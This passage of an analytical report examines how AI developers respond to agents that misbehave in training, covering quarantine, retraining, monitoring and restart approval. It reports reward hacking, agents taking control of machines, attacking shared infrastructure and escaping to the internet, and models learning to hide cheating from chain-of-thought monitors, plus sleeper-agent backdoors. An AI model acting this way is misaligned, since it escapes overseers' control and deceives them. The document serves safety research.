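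Deleting the weights would be safer in one respect, but investigators could then no longer run the model to find out why it behaved as it did. Quarantine preserves that evidence, but it works best with a procedure that lets outside investigators use the model under supervision, because otherwise only the company can examine it.

OpenAI also halted derivative models. A derivative made by further training starts from the same weights and may keep the same behavior. A derivative made by distillation learns from the original model's outputs, and removing suspicious outputs before training may not make the derivative safe. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the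 two models were built on different base models.

A company that quarantines a model needs to know which other models learned from it. OpenAI now plans to evaluate the alignment of models it uses as teachers, including those it never releases.

### Paying agents to report a broken task

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a test website, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI tries to repair tasks like this, but its training is so large that some always remain.

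OpenAI explains that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. OpenAI wants to keep this persistence because it is useful, but it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

In an invented example of such a reward, solving a task earns 1. Honest work on a solvable task succeeds half the time, and cheating earns the full reward 30% of the time on any task. A correct report that a task is broken earns 0.5, and a false report earns nothing.

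| Chance that the task is broken | Keep working honestly | Cheat | Report the task as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 = **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 = **0.40** |

Without the reward for reporting, cheating would earn the most reward on the task that is probably broken. If cheating succeeded half the time instead, it would earn the most in both rows, so the developer still has to close off ways to cheat and penalise the cheating it finds.

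Rewarding every report with 0.5, whether true or false, would lead the agent to give up on the first task as well. Grading therefore requires knowing which tasks are broken, and nobody has a complete list for ExploitGym. Developers can break some tasks on purpose so that they know those are broken, but this works only if agents don't learn to recognise them.

OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their task when they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive peers. An agent trained this way should ignore another agent's "GO". It should still obey a genuine order to stop. In the ShutdownMod tests, Qwen ignored every forged order but also almost half of the real ones, which suggests that models will need careful training to tell the two apart.

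### When to intervene during training

OpenAI will also set thresholds for acting on misbehaviour while a model is training. It will contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next run, depending on severity. Its report gives no figures for these thresholds.

Teams need to measure both how serious and how common the misbehaviour is, since unauthorised communication became more serious in one training run while its overall rate barely changed. Setting the thresholds before training starts also seems important, because a team that has watched a model improve for weeks will be tempted to accept the latest figure.

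Correcting a problem during the run is the hardest of the three responses to do well. The obvious correction, penalising whatever the monitor flags, can make the monitor useless.

### How training against a monitor hides reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the danger. They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass the tests without writing working code. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions.

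The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged it. This stopped some of the cheating but not most of it. The model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect them.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if it is flagged. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Cheating attempts always pass, but the monitor flags 95% of the cheats that the model plans openly and 10% of those it doesn't mention.

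- Honest work earns 0.20 on average.
- Open cheating earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.
- Silent cheating earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honest work, as the developers intended. But if the model ever cheats without mentioning it, even by chance, reinforcement learning will favour that over both open cheating and honest work, whether or not the model knows that a monitor exists.

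Hiding the reasoning from the grader is a natural but incomplete precaution. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues penalised only the final output, and the reasoning still became harder to monitor. They identify two causes. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may carry the habit into its reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning also tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training rewards it indirectly.

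Having separate models write the reasoning and the answer reduced the effect, as did applying the penalty only to the answer. Compared with ordinary training, these methods gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning.

A developer can also apply this pressure by mistake. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several GPT-5 models, against its own policy. The company found no clear evidence of harm, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning would leave little evidence.

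OpenAI's new graders will assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The risk is smaller if they judge only actions than if they also read the reasoning, but OpenAI didn't specify which they do in its August reports. It is safer to use a chain-of-thought monitor to find faulty tasks, which staff then repair. Even then, a team that keeps discarding the model versions its monitor flags will select for versions the monitor misses. It should therefore reserve at least one monitor solely for the final check.

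### What the 100-fold reduction shows

OpenAI found that adding its ChatGPT harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold, without further training. In experiments it calls preliminary, it found a similar drop with its Codex set-up.

This is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, and it suggests that internal tests should use the production set-up unless there is a good reason not to. But the weights are the same with or without the instructions. If half of the agents attacked surrounding systems in the bare set-up, a 100-fold cut would still leave 1 in 200. Among 20,000 agents, that is 100, which is more than enough to start a message board.

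The reduction also may not last when other agents urge a model to ignore its instructions. In July, the agents' instructions already limited them to the specified flaw, and hundreds joined the attack anyway. The production instructions are evidently better, but OpenAI hasn't reported how well they work under that kind of pressure.

A later test suggests what remains in the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding honeypots, tempting targets outside the assigned task, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued them in 56% of tests. Sol was already a public product, so its users depended on those safeguards to restrain this tendency.

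Astra never pursued the honeypots, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra could then stop, look for a safer alternative, try a similar command or get around the reviewer. It never tried to get around the reviewer. These results are better evidence of a changed disposition than the 100-fold reduction, because the cyber safeguards were only observing during the honeypot test. However, Astra differs from Sol in many ways, from its early training data to its grading, so the tests can't identify which change helped. Astra may also have recognised the honeypots as a test.

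### Retraining, unlearning, rollback and retirement

A developer that decides to change the model can start with targeted retraining, which rewards the behaviour it wants. gentic.news reports that OpenAI used small amounts of reinforcement learning to train a model on traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and that the model improved on 44 of 53 safety benchmarks. Training on health questions also improved its results on reward hacking, so the effect extended beyond the subject of the training.

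But retraining may change a model's behaviour only in situations like those it was trained on. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training based on chat made them behave well in chat but not when they worked as agents. More varied safety training was effective, and so was telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, which stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

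Retraining can also miss behaviour that appears only in response to a cue. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the unsafe behaviour taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

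Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model's weights, such as a password or the details of an attack, but it often hides the knowledge instead. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied several methods and then retrained the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. Unlearning is also a poor match for what went wrong in July, because persistence isn't a fact that could be removed, and removing the hacking skill would have removed what OpenAI wanted to measure.

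Rolling a model back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything it has learned since, including anything useful. Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview in February. Choosing a checkpoint from before the trouble began is difficult. OpenAI's first sign of agents leaving files in its store dates from April 20, before it started training the new research models in May and June, so some of the behaviour may predate those runs. A rolled-back model will also relearn the behaviour if it returns to the same tasks.

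Retirement is the most certain remedy for a single model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so retiring it would disrupt relatively little, while withdrawing Sol would affect everyone who uses it. But retiring a model doesn't fix the method that produced it. If investigators have found the cause and corrected the tasks, rolling the model back and retraining it seems best. If they can't find the cause, retirement is safer because the company can't know which checkpoint is clean.

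### How many clean runs a fix needs

Whatever the remedy, the developer has to test whether it worked. Suppose a repaired agent still misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that *n* independent test runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 clean runs. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,700 runs.

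| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails | Agents misbehaving among 20,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 0.2 |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so even a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 would have been far too high. For a 95% chance that none of 20,000 agents misbehaves, the rate has to be below about 1 in 390,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take nearly 1.2 million runs without misbehavior. Most companies won't run that many tests, so they still need isolation and monitoring that can handle a misbehaving agent the tests missed.

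OpenAI doesn't give the number of honeypot tests in which Astra made no attempt. If there were 100, the absence of attempts would rule out only attempt rates above about 3%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A developer could reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each, but if misbehaviour depends mainly on the task, those runs are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. If none of them showed misbehaviour, the developer could conclude only that at most about 10% of tasks provoke it. Testing a wide range of tasks is therefore more informative than repeating a few many times, and tests should concentrate on the hardest tasks, as OpenAI's honeypots did.

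Repeating a test doesn't help if the test leaves out whatever triggers the behaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time when it finds messages from other agents, and never otherwise. Tests on isolated agents would never show the misbehaviour, however many were run. If 1,200 agents then found a message board, as in July, about 120 of them would misbehave. Repeated tests would also miss the problem if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

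### OpenAI's restarts after July

OpenAI was much more careful after July 20 than it had been on July 7. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then considered each workload separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

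| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 18 | Smaller training runs and evaluations are under way, but the largest planned run is on hold and many workloads remain paused |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 20 | An agent reaches the internet from a training environment, and OpenAI later pauses training of its most capable models |
| October 23 | OpenAI announces that it has resumed this training, without internet access |

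Deciding separately when each workload can restart lets harmless research resume early and keeps the strictest conditions for the riskiest work. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests. It estimates that monitoring, one of the conditions, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

This approach has a weakness in a network, because workloads that look safe separately may share a service, as OpenAI's workloads shared the software store. Whoever approves a workload should also check which services it shares with others and whether anything from before the halt remains in them.

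The September escape came 23 days after the large run restarted. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Again a route had been left open, this time by an ordinary mistake. No review catches every such error, so the escape doesn't prove that the August restart was wrong, but a model that had fully learned to stay within its task would not have used the opening.

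For the October restart, OpenAI gave its models fewer opportunities to repeat July's failures. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access for training its most advanced models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These are the same kinds of failure as in July, and finding them in a deliberate attack is much better than finding them after a restart.

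### Who approves a restart

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company safety leaders, reviews safeguards and advises management, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI says its remedies after July went through this process, but in August it was still working out who could approve restoring a halted system. The process includes no outsiders, whereas the government checked Anthropic's fix before Fable 5 was restored, though no law required the check.

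Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI proposed a more formal basis for the decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a reasoned argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of those industries.

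Even a rough safety case would have been useful on July 7, because its writers would have had to explain why agents had attacked the store and why they wouldn't do it again. Rebuilding the server didn't resolve either question. A safety case is most useful if the person who approves it doesn't work on the project waiting to restart. After an attack on another company, an outside reviewer should probably have to agree as well, since people outside the developer also bear the risk.

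The approval should also set the size of the first batch and the signs that would stop it. A small batch limits the damage and tests the agents under real conditions, but it can miss dangers that appear only when many agents are running. If 1 agent in 1,000 leaves a note for the others, a batch of 300 has a 26% chance of including such an agent, and even then the others may not respond to the note. Each large increase in the number of agents therefore needs its own period of close monitoring, even if every smaller batch showed no problems.
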